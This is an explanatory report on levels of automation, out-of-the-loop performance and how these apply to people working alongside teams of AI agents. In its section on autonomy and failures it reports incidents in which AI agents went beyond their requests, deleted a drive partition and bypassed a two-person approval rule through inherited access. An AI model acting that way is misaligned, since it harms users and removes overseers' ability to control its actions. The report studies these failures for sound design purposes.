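# Levels of automation, out-of-the-loop performance, and people who work as peers of AI agents

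## Operators, teammates and teams of AI agents: the background

Human-factors research is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines around what people can and cannot do. Since the 1970s, much of it has dealt with what happens to pilots, power-plant operators and others when automation takes over part of the work they used to do by hand. One especially well-known result is a scheme of levels and stages of automation, which classifies machines by how much of a job they do and which parts. Another is the finding that people who only watch a machine often respond badly when it fails, which researchers call being "out of the loop".

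Most of that work concerned a person in charge of a machine. During 2026, software companies began to sell AI systems meant to work alongside people on the same code, documents and chat channels. A person in such a team may have no machine to control and instead do their own job while AI systems do the jobs around it. It is still unclear how well the older research predicts that person's performance.

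### AI agents and agent teams

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text or code in response to text. Its tools are ordinary software that lets it search and edit files, run programs or send messages. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) contrast agents with chatbots, which produce a single output for each query. Given a bug report, a chatbot might suggest a fix, while an agent can find the faulty file, change it, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The person may not look at any of this work until the agent has finished.

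An agent team is a group of agents that divide work and exchange messages or files. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an experimental agent team feature that is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how it works. A person describes a job in plain language to one agent, which becomes the lead. The lead starts the other agents, breaks the job into tasks and puts them on a shared list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. An agent that finishes one task takes the next available one, and a file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task at the same time.

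The agents write to one another through mailboxes, which are files on the user's computer. They need a channel because each agent has its own context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. A new agent starts with the project's standing instructions and the lead's opening prompt, but not the lead's earlier conversation with the person. A detail the person gave the lead earlier may therefore be missing from every other agent's context.

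Anthropic recommends three to five agents for most jobs, with five or six tasks per agent. It also recommends giving each agent separate files, because two agents that edit the same file overwrite each other's work. Agents sometimes finish a task without marking it complete on the task list, which delays any tasks that depend on it until someone notices.

### Shared workspaces

A shared workspace is anything that people and agents can all read and change, such as a document, a chat channel, a calendar, a budget, or a code repository, which stores a program's files and their history. A Claude Code team usually has one human member because it runs in one person's session, while agents in a group chat work with many people. Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, says people usually use coding agents one-on-one, out of everyone else's sight. In August 2026, Slack,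 a workplace chat service, launched a product that moves this work into channels, where a whole team can watch and steer agents from several vendors.

Anthropic had released Claude Tag two months earlier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), Claude joins a Slack channel as a team member, and a single Claude works with everyone there. Anyone in the channel can give it a task, see what it is working on and continue a conversation that a colleague started. It can schedule tasks for itself over hours or days. If an optional "ambient" setting is on, it also follows up, unasked, on threads that have gone quiet. Anthropic's setup guide, *Claude Tag*, adds that administrators give Claude its own credentials and that its access depends on the channel, not on who is asking. Anthropic says its internal version of the tool creates 65% of its product team's code.

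Microsoft has gone further in giving agents the outward status of staff. Its *Agent 365 Identity* describes a preview in which an agent can have a user account with its own mailbox and a place in the organisation chart, and colleagues can mention it by name in a document as they would mention one another. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing them, since the launch in May. That figure covers all registered agents and does not show how many have accounts like these or work among people.

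*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, describes "Team Agent", an agent of this type that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It had its own account, and teams gave it access to folders and documents as they would a new colleague. It answered questions and summarised discussions on request. It also acted without being asked, for example by filing a bug report after reading a chat discussion, or scheduling a meeting that the conversation seemed to call for. Team members could keep a message from it by adding the tag #NoAgent. The agent gave more than 11,000 responses in those months, so teams were using it regularly.

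### Supervisory control and situation awareness

The older research starts with the operator, a person who controls or monitors a machine and has to take over when it fails. Most operators in these studies work under supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine does the continuous work. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who with colleagues distinguished supervisory control from direct teleoperation, in which a person steers a distant machine by hand. Under supervisory control, the machine has its own loop, in which sensors send readings to a controller, the controller drives motors or valves, and the sensors register the effect. A longer loop connects the machine to a person, who can monitor, operate or reprogram it.

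Suppose an airline pilot sets the autopilot to climb to 37,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. The autopilot then moves the control surfaces many times a second while the pilot watches the instruments. At high altitude, the air is thin and the engines have little power to spare. On many aircraft, the autopilot in this mode will still hold the climb rate by raising the nose, and the aircraft slows down.

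At that point the pilot needs situation awareness. In the standard definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, this means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The pilot has to see that the airspeed is falling and understand that this is because the engines are already producing all the thrust they can and the autopilot is trading speed for height. The pilot also has to anticipate that, at this rate, the aircraft will be close to a stall before it reaches 37,000 feet. Mitchell and colleagues define situation awareness more narrowly, as perception and comprehension. This leaves out anticipation, which matters here because it gives the pilot time to ask for a gentler climb while the problem is still small.

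The phrase "in the loop" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. A person in the control loop takes actions that change what the machine does. A person in the information loop is kept informed, as a colleague might be, and Wilson and colleagues point out that this sense carries no expectation that the person will normally act. They read a much-cited 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris on out-of-the-loop performance as mainly about information. Control and information often go together in a cockpit, since a pilot who flies by hand learns the state of the aircraft by flying it. In a shared workspace, however, someone may read every message in a channel and control nothing in it, or closely control one part of the work without knowing what is happening in the rest.

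### Operator, approver and peer

People who work with AI agents can be operators in the traditional sense. A developer who watches an agent's every command, ready to stop it and finish the job by hand, is in much the same position as a pilot monitoring an autopilot.

More often the person is an approver, whose consent an agent needs before it takes certain actions but who is otherwise not involved in its work. In Claude Code's agent teams, an agent that wants to run a command outside its permissions triggers a prompt in the lead's session, where the person answers it. No other agent can consent on the person's behalf. The person can approve common operations in advance, which Anthropic suggests when the prompts become too frequent. Plans are an exception, because the software approves them without review as soon as an agent submits them to the lead.

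Mitchell and colleagues argue that approving an agent's actions is demanding, even though an approver, unlike an operator, need not watch all the time. To judge a single request well, they say, the approver has to assess it as an expert in the task would, follow the agent's plan over many steps, and keep track of what the agent has already done. The role is older than AI agents. Wilson and colleagues note that the aviation researcher Charles Billings wrote in 1991 of "management by consent", an approach to cockpit automation that requires the pilot's involvement and so some awareness of what the automation is about to do.

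A peer is a team member who has work of their own, depends on the others' work, and neither commands nor approves all of it. Human colleagues are ordinarily peers in this sense, but people who work as peers of AI agents are harder to find than the marketing suggests. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes teams at the company in which people and agents share one roster and work in the same threads, so that anyone can pick up where another left off. The people on these teams are still supervisors and approvers, because they set the strategy that Claude executes and, in the article's example of agents that maintain a codebase, they set the goals and review the output.

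Researchers have used the word "teammate" just as loosely. Qadri and colleagues cite a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teams. Nearly half examined what the reviewers call an assistant, where one person and one AI system take turns, and the person is in command and always starts the action. The label on a product or an experiment is therefore a poor guide to the person's role. It is safer to ask what work the person does, whose output they need, and which actions need their consent.

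### An invented example: one engineer and four agents

In an invented example, an online shop has one software engineer and four AI agents, who share a code repository and a chat channel. One agent, the planner, splits the work into tasks and posts them on a shared list. Two agents write code. The first coder is responsible for the shopping cart and the second for the product catalogue. The fourth agent, the tester, runs tests on every change and reports failures in the channel. The engineer owns the payments module, which charges customers' cards and issues refunds, and writes its code herself. She did not assign the agents their tasks and does not approve everything they do.

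Her work depends on theirs. The payments module takes its prices from the catalogue, which stores them in cents, so €19.99 appears as 1999. One morning the planner adds a task to show prices in several currencies, and the second coder changes the catalogue to store 19.99 instead. The tester runs the catalogue's tests and they pass. The payments tests pass too, because they use made-up prices and never read the catalogue. If nobody fixes this, the shop will soon charge about 20 cents for a €19.99 order. The second coder posted a note about the new format in the channel, among thirty other messages, while the engineer was busy with a fault in the refunds code.

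An operator in her place would have watched the second coder's changes as they were made, with a duty to step in. An approver would have received a prompt to allow or refuse the agent's change to the catalogue's format, and the outcome would have depended on how well she judged that one request. As a peer, she had a message she might or might not read and good knowledge of the one module where the error would show, but no duty to step in and no prompt to answer. She could hold more than one of these roles in a day. A permission prompt from the first coder would make her an approver for half a minute, and if the second coder stalled before a deadline, she might have to take over the catalogue herself, as an operator takes over a failing machine.

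### The question

Researchers disagree about how much of the older work applies to systems like these. Mitchell and colleagues apply it directly, arguing that people who oversee AI agents face the out-of-the-loop problem that human-factors researchers described in operators, and that designers of agents should borrow the remedies. Wilson and colleagues doubt that the idea of a loop fits AI decision systems. A robot's controller sends instructions back to the same machine that its sensors observe, but a decision system draws information from many places and its decision does not routinely return to them.

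That objection is stronger for a system that recommends how urgently to treat a patient than for a coding agent, which changes a file, runs the tests and reads the result. The second coder in the example has a loop in Sheridan's sense. The person's position beside the agent is a bigger obstacle to applying the old findings. The engineer is as directly involved in the payments code as a pilot flying by hand is in the flight. She is less involved in the catalogue than a pilot using autopilot, who still has to monitor it. She also works with four agents, rather than one machine, and can exchange messages with them.

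There is little direct evidence on people in the engineer's position. Qadri and colleagues observe that most experiments with AI "teammates" have used single-user chatbots, video-game bots or a hidden human playing the AI. The sessions were short, and the human members were often strangers. Much of what we can predict about her must therefore come from research on operators. Which of those findings apply to her?

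## Levels and stages of automation

To apply findings about operators to the engineer, we need a way to describe how much of a job a machine is doing. Most of the relevant experiments compare people who had more help from a machine with people who had less, and researchers describe that help in levels and stages. The best-known scale of levels came from research on undersea robots.

### Ten levels for undersea work

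In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. The jobs included searching, recovering objects and handling equipment. By the late 1970s, divers were working at depths that put their lives at serious risk, and a submersible with a crew needed an expensive pressure hull and life support. A remote-controlled vehicle avoided both problems. However, its operator had to cope with murky water, a clumsy arm and delayed signals, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work unaided.

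The compromise was to let a computer handle short stretches of the job. At the MIT laboratory that produced the report, researchers were building an arm that an operator could teach to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded that position, and recorded a half turn and a pull. If the arm met resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer repeated the turn. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator. *Human control of AI systems*, a 2024 article, lists five steps in a supervisor's job, all of which the operator might do while the arm turns the nut: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience.

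Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes how a person and a computer can divide up a decision in work like this. Later authors have reworded it, and the version in general use runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
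6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without involving the person at all.

The scale is now used well beyond undersea work. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applies it to AI systems in medicine, and PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, recommends it as the most comprehensive list of levels. In PetroWiki's version of level 1, the person does the whole task except for the machine's operation. That wording suits teleoperation better, since someone on a ship can make every decision about the nut but cannot turn it by hand.

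The ten levels differ in several ways. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice. At levels 5 and 6 the computer has already chosen, and the levels differ in whether it needs consent or only has to leave time for an objection. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. In the online shop, the second coder's note about the new price format puts that change at level 7 for the engineer. If she never reads the note, she knows no more than she would at level 10, but the scale doesn't capture this because it covers only whether the computer reports, not whether anyone takes in the report.

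It also leaves out much of the work that comes before a decision, such as collecting and interpreting the information needed to list sensible options. A machine can do that work too.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four classes of function, which later researchers usually call stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In a hospital, for example, a monitor might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, one program might combine them into a diagnosis, another might recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver it.

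Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a computer could make the diagnosis alone and leave the treatment to the doctor, or the doctor could make the diagnosis and let a computer choose the treatment. Both systems are roughly half automated, but the doctor does different work and needs to know different things in each.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design procedure. Designers first pick which stages to automate and propose a level for each. They then apply the primary criteria, which concern whether the people who work with the system will have a manageable workload, whether they will keep their situation awareness and skills, and whether they will become complacent, checking the machine less than its error rate warrants. If the design does poorly on these criteria, the designers change the stages or levels and try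 again. Once it does well, they apply the secondary criteria, which include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

Suppose the online shop wants to automate refunds. Software could collect the order history, estimate whether a claim is genuine, decide whether to pay, and make the payment. The shop first proposes to automate all four stages completely. Applying the primary criteria, the designers notice that the refunds staff would have less to do but would also stop seeing patterns, such as a faulty kettle that dozens of customers have sent back. After a year or two, the staff might be poor judges of a doubtful claim. So the designers keep the first two stages automatic and have the software only recommend a decision. They might then use the secondary criteria to relax this rule for small sums. If the software is nearly always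 right and a mistake costs €10, the shop could let it pay small claims alone but still require a person to approve a claim for €2,000.

The order of the criteria matters because a very reliable machine can do well on the secondary criteria but badly on the primary ones, since people tend to stop checking machines that rarely fail.

The procedure works only if designers can predict how people will perform at a given stage and level. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the framework predicts this well and ask why design guidance still relies on it. For example, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, includes a list of levels in the automation chapter of its 2003 design standard. The same chapter requires designers to keep the user in command, with the automation in a "subservient role", and to give users an active part in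 the work at every level. These rules are sensible for a cockpit or a control room, but they do not fit a peer, who is not in command of the other team members' work.

### Ranking systems by degree of automation

Once a system has a separate level at each stage, it may no longer be obvious which of two systems is more automated. Researchers deal with this by combining level and stage into a rank order called the degree of automation. It rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

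- A higher level counts as more automation than a lower one.
- A later stage counts as more automation than an earlier one.
- It follows that a combination of higher levels and more automated stages counts as more automation.

The agent that tests the shop's code has a higher degree of automation if it finds the exact cause of each failure than if it narrows the cause to a few possibilities. The degree would be higher still if the agent also chose a fix, and higher again if it applied the fix.

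Ranking later stages above earlier ones is a convention, but a reasonable one, because systems that choose or carry out actions usually also collect and analyse the information, which leaves the person less to do.

The postulates do not rank a system with a higher level of automation at an earlier stage against one with a lower level at a later stage. Suppose the shop has to choose between two new testing tools. Tool A does more of the analysis because it finds the exact cause of every failure, but it suggests no fixes. Tool B only narrows the cause to a few possibilities, but it does more of the deciding because it lists some possible fixes.

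Adding up scores can't settle which tool is more automated, because the scores only show an order. If manual is 0, low is 1 and high is 2, Tool A scores 2 for analysis and 0 for decisions, Tool B scores 1 for each, and they tie. If high is 3 instead, Tool A is more automated, by 3 to 2. If high is 1.5, Tool B is more automated, by 2 to 1.5. All three scorings keep manual below low and low below high. To choose between them, we would need to know how much automation of analysis is equivalent to a given amount of automation of decisions, and nobody has a scale for that.

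Experiments on degree of automation have mostly avoided such pairs. Even if they show that people recover worse from failures at higher degrees of automation, the shop can't use them to determine which of these tools would leave the engineer better prepared.

### Profiling the four-agent team

The same method can describe the shop's four agents if we take the function to be changing the shop's software. The choice of function matters because the planner doesn't carry out any software changes, but if the function were planning the work, posting tasks would count as carrying out its decisions.

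| Agent | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | High: reads requests and the repository | High: works out what each request involves | High: chooses the tasks | None: changes no code |
| First coder | High: reads the cart's code | High: works out what needs to change | High: chooses the change | Medium: edits code but needs permission for some commands |
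| Second coder | High: reads the catalogue's code | High: works out what needs to change | High: chooses the change | High: edits code and posts a note afterwards |
| Tester | High: runs tests on every change | Low: reports passes and failures, not causes | None | None |

Under the three postulates, the tester has the lowest degree of automation, followed by the planner, the first coder and the second coder. This ranking does not give the team as a whole a level. An average would have the same problem as the scores for the testing tools. The highest degree in the team fits the catalogue, where the second coder does everything, but is badly wrong for the payments module, which the engineer writes by hand. The lowest degree fits neither the catalogue nor the payments module.

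Profiling one change instead of one agent would not help either. When the shop added prices in several currencies, the planner chose the task, the second coder chose the new format and made the change, and the tester collected the results. Every stage looks highly automated except the analysis of the test results, yet nobody worked out how the new format would affect payments. The 2000 model runs from fully manual to fully automatic, so under the model the person does whatever the machine does not. But the engineer did not know there was anything to analyse, and no agent had the job. The profile cannot show work that nobody was assigned, which is one reason some researchers think levels are the wrong way to describe a team.

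### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Since 2023, researchers have proposed new scales for AI systems that act on their own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers the most useful one for this report. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role.

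To show the difference, they imagine one agent that is asked to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model and tools stay the same throughout.

- **Operator:** the user plans the research and does much of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- **Collaborator:** the two agree on a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
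- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's advice. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs agreement to a consequential step.
- **Observer:** the user can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

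The consultant and approver roles are hard to tell apart. Before writing the report, an agent might ask a user who is a consultant what they want from it, whereas it would pick a format itself and ask an approver to accept or reject it. Feng and colleagues use "operator" more narrowly than human-factors researchers, for whom an operator may do little except watch.

This scale adds to the older ones by spelling out what the person can do at each level, including whether they can edit, pause or take over the work, and by separating an agent's autonomy from its capabilities. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised and do very little harm, while one with access to a company's whole network might have to ask before every step. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose a level of autonomy deliberately and need not raise it each time a better model comes out.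 They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

Their proposed test for an agent's level fits less well with their argument for separating autonomy from capability, because it would measure both together. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reached a chosen success rate, they would assign it the level where the user only observes. Otherwise they would add the help an approver gives, then the help a consultant gives, and so on until the agent succeeded. A more capable model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its developer had given users the same controls.

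Feng and colleagues also allow an agent's user to be another agent, since they define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, the planner is therefore the second coder's user, and the engineer has no role on the scale with respect to the catalogue. The closest match is the collaborator, who has tasks of their own. But a collaborator helps plan the agent's work and can take it over at will, while the engineer had no say in the new price format.

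Feng and colleagues suggest mixing levels within a team of agents. If every agent needed an operator, they would all wait for instructions, but if every agent had only an observer, they might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or debug the system. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it and no way to derive the team's level from the levels of its agents.

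In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare this scale with several others. Morris and colleagues (2023) name their levels after the AI's role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted their levels, which describe how much the AI can do alone, from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the AI does |
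| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Tool | A single task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take control |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Approver | Expert | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | All tasks, without oversight |

A "level 3 agent" could therefore be one that asks its user for advice, one that works with its user as an equal, or one that does most tasks alone. "Consultant" refers to the person in one column and the AI in the next.

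These scales use new vocabulary but keep the basic shape of the one from 1978. They run along a single line from a person who does the work to a machine that does it, and they usually assume one agent and one user. The resemblance is clearest in a four-level scheme from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which Lassiter and Bent also describe. The system makes recommendations (levels 2 to 4 of the undersea scale), acts if a person approves (level 5), acts unless a person stops it (level 6), or acts with no human involvement (levels 7 to 10). The OECD scheme leaves out the old distinctions about what the computer reports afterwards, which were the most relevant part of the undersea scale for someone in the engineer's position.

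Single-label scales also leave out the four stages. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend or explain; how far the workflow can run without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale at all and argues that designers can aim for high automation and high human control at once. A modest example would be a coding agent that does all the editing in a repository where anyone can stop it and reverse any change.

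Single labels are still convenient for people who write rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

### How failures change with autonomy

Rules like these would be easier to justify if we knew how an agent's level of autonomy affects the way it fails. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, using 695 documented incidents from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They included only cases in which a deployed system had failed in its interactions with the people who used or encountered it. They sorted the incidents by what had gone wrong between the people and the system and identified 12 failure modes, several of which could occur in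 the same incident.

The researchers also sorted the incidents into two bands of autonomy. In the low band (453 incidents), a person was involved in each contribution the system made, as in an ordinary chat. In the high band (242 incidents), the system led the work, and the person delegated it, approved it or watched. Two coders independently checked a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely on the bands.

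| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or what its role was | 63 | 25 |
| People could not tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| People could not see what the system was doing | 19 | 19 |
| People could not easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| The system went beyond what the person had asked for | 170 | 91 |
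| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| The system's behaviour drifted over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Permission for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 |
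| People came to depend on the system | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred in both bands, but they took different forms. In a low-autonomy case, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and the tool lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Both systems went beyond the request, but the student could choose not to use the offensive picture, while the agent had already spent the journalist's money.

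Failures at high levels of autonomy could also affect people who had nothing to do with the agent. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place.

Other actions were irreversible because they destroyed what was needed to repair the damage. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's temporary files, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. False statements from a chatbot can also persist, and Microsoft's Copilot repeated defamatory claims about a German journalist three days after their removal. But Copilot was still generating those claims, so a correction could in principle have stopped them.

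Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can do about a failure depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. They point to how much the agent does before a person is next involved, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo the result. Lowering the level of autonomy therefore changes the form of a failure but does not rule it out. Adding an approval step may not work either. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours.

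The study includes at least six low-autonomy cases of each failure mode, so it shows that low autonomy does not rule any of them out. Its counts cannot show how common each failure is, because they depend on which cases journalists and the databases picked up. The differences between the autonomy bands also partly reflect differences between products. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots and voice assistants, and the high-autonomy cases fall largely in the later years of a record that runs from 2016 to 2026. Wang and colleagues recommend a cleaner test, which they did not run, that would keep the model and the task the same and change only the person's involvement.

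A scale with only two bands is also very coarse. Someone who approves an agent's plan beforehand and someone who reads a summary afterwards both fall in the high band, although only the first can stop the agent before it acts. The study also leaves out failures that occur entirely among agents, unless the consequences reach people. If the shop's new price format broke the payments module, the error would be eligible for the study only once it had affected someone, such as a customer.

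## How being out of the loop harms performance

Suppose the second coder stalls halfway through its changes to the catalogue and the engineer has to finish the job. She is a good programmer, but she has paid little attention to the catalogue for weeks. She does not know that the catalogue now stores prices in the form 19.99, which files the agent has already changed, or what it was going to do next. This is out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, a person's loss of current knowledge about a process that a machine has been running. If it makes her slower or more error-prone than someone who had been writing the catalogue's code all along, the difference is the out-of-the-loop decrement. Unfamiliarity does not always lead to a decrement. For example, she could correct a spelling mistake on a product page without knowing about the new price format.

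Complacency, or checking a machine too little, is one way to lose track of its work. The engineer might stop reading the second coder's notes after two hundred harmless ones. But she could also check as often as the agent's record warrants and still fall behind because she has her own work to do.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, is a different problem from being out of date. She would show it if the planner reported that the payments module needed no changes and she agreed, although the code in front of her showed otherwise. Long-term loss of skill is also a separate problem. If she had written no code for two years, an hour with the catalogue's change history might bring her up to date, but it would not restore her ability.

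Some researchers use "out of the loop" more broadly. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) counts complacency and the loss of manual skill among the consequences of being out of the loop. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) lists complacency, automation bias and skill loss as separate topics. Keeping them apart makes the experiments easier to interpret, because any of them could explain a poor response to a failure. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, also separate detecting a failure, which the earliest experiments studied, from understanding the state of the system.

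### Controlling a system and watching it

By the mid-1970s, two studies had produced opposite results on whether people detect failures sooner when controlling a system or when watching it. In Young's study, people who only watched took two to five times as long to notice a change in the system's behaviour. In Ephrath's study, people landing a simulated aircraft noticed failures sooner, and missed fewer, when an autopilot was doing the part of the flying that failed. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tested whether differences in workload explained the conflict.

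Five student pilots watched a small screen on which a cursor followed a wandering target. In some trials the student steered the cursor with a joystick, and in others he only watched an autopilot steer it. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot for each student so that its tracking errors were about as large as his own.

A failure was a sudden change in how the cursor responded to the stick. In the notation of control engineering, the response was

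(1 − a)/s + a/s²

where the first term makes the cursor's speed depend on the position of the stick, and the second makes its acceleration depend on it. Normally *a* was 0.3, so speed had more weight. In a failure, *a* jumped to 0.9, and the cursor behaved more like a puck on ice, which keeps sliding after the push has ended. The student pressed a trigger when he noticed, which restored the normal response. If he had not noticed after six seconds, the computer restored it anyway.

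Being out of the loop delayed detection in this experiment: the students noticed failures considerably later when they were watching than when they were steering. They did not notice fewer of them, however. With no other task, they caught an average of about 48% of failures while steering and 69% while watching. They also raised slightly more false alarms while watching, and once Wickens and Kessel allowed for these, watching was only slightly more accurate.

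In some trials, the students also had to keep an unstable cursor centred with their left hand. This extra task made detection worse in both roles but did not reduce the speed advantage of steering, so workload did not seem to explain why Young and Ephrath had disagreed.

Wickens and Kessel proposed that someone steering starts to compensate for the changed response within a second or two and can feel their hand moving differently, while someone watching sees only the cursor's errors. The recordings fit this explanation. The students' stick movements became faster after a failure, and the number of detections rose steeply for a little over a second, then more slowly. The same explanation could also account for Ephrath's result. The failures in that study gradually pushed the aircraft off its path without changing how it responded to the controls, so flying by hand gave little extra information.

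A later test did not support the simplest version of this idea. Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that resisted the hand with one that did not. Removing the resistance should have weakened the feel of the stick, but it did not make people worse at detecting failures (described in *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on detecting failures).

Every student in the first study did both jobs, but in *The Internal Model* (1978), Kessel and Wickens split 18 students into separate groups. One group steered for three days and then watched for three days, another did the reverse, and a third watched throughout. This time, the students who steered were more accurate as well as faster. Their lead on a combined score for speed and accuracy was roughly five times as large as in the first study. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the students in the first study, who alternated between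 the jobs, had picked up a habit of relying on the screen from watching, and kept doing so even when the feel of the stick was a better guide.

When the groups switched jobs, practice carried over in only one direction. Students who had steered first detected failures better than students who were watching for the first time. The group that kept watching showed no such improvement after three days of practice. Students who had watched first had a small advantage when they began to steer, but it disappeared by the second day. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) reports the same asymmetry.

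These experiments isolate the detection of failures from complacency and recovery. Failures occurred about every thirty seconds and the students knew to expect them, so they had no long quiet spell in which to become complacent. They also never had to take over, because pressing the trigger repaired the system.

These findings may not hold for harder jobs. Gawron also describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility while an autopilot did all, some or none of the flying. The pilots missed failures only in the parts of the flying that they were doing by hand. In 1981, Rouse suggested a way to reconcile the findings: having to control a system helps people detect failures if the work gives them relevant cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, but otherwise only adds to their workload.

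By this rule, the engineer's own work would not help her notice the change in the catalogue. Her payments tests use made-up prices, so they contain no sign of the new format, and the fault in the refunds code takes attention she might have given to the channel. If her tests used real prices from the catalogue, the same work would alert her to the change.

### Bainbridge's argument

If the best watchers are people who used to do the job, a factory that automates the job will eventually run out of them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, raised this concern about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations. Her paper is an argument, not an experiment, and its central line of reasoning runs roughly like this:

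1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes monitoring the machine and taking over when it cannot cope.
2. To take over, the operator needs skill at the controls, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its current state.
3. People acquire and keep these things mainly by running the process.
4. Once a machine runs the process, the operator no longer does.
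5. The machine is most likely to need help when something is wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

Automation gives the operator a job that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which Bainbridge supports with evidence from control rooms. Experienced operators move a process's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while novices make it swing above and below the target. Physical skills like this fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice, and may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction.

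Operators also need time to understand the current state of a process. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used this time to make predictions and decisions that would be useful later, such as which part of the plant would need attention next, rather than to memorise readings. Someone who has to take over at once must act without this preparation.

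Bainbridge also argues that an operator who only monitors, and calls for help if something goes wrong, does not avoid these difficulties. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

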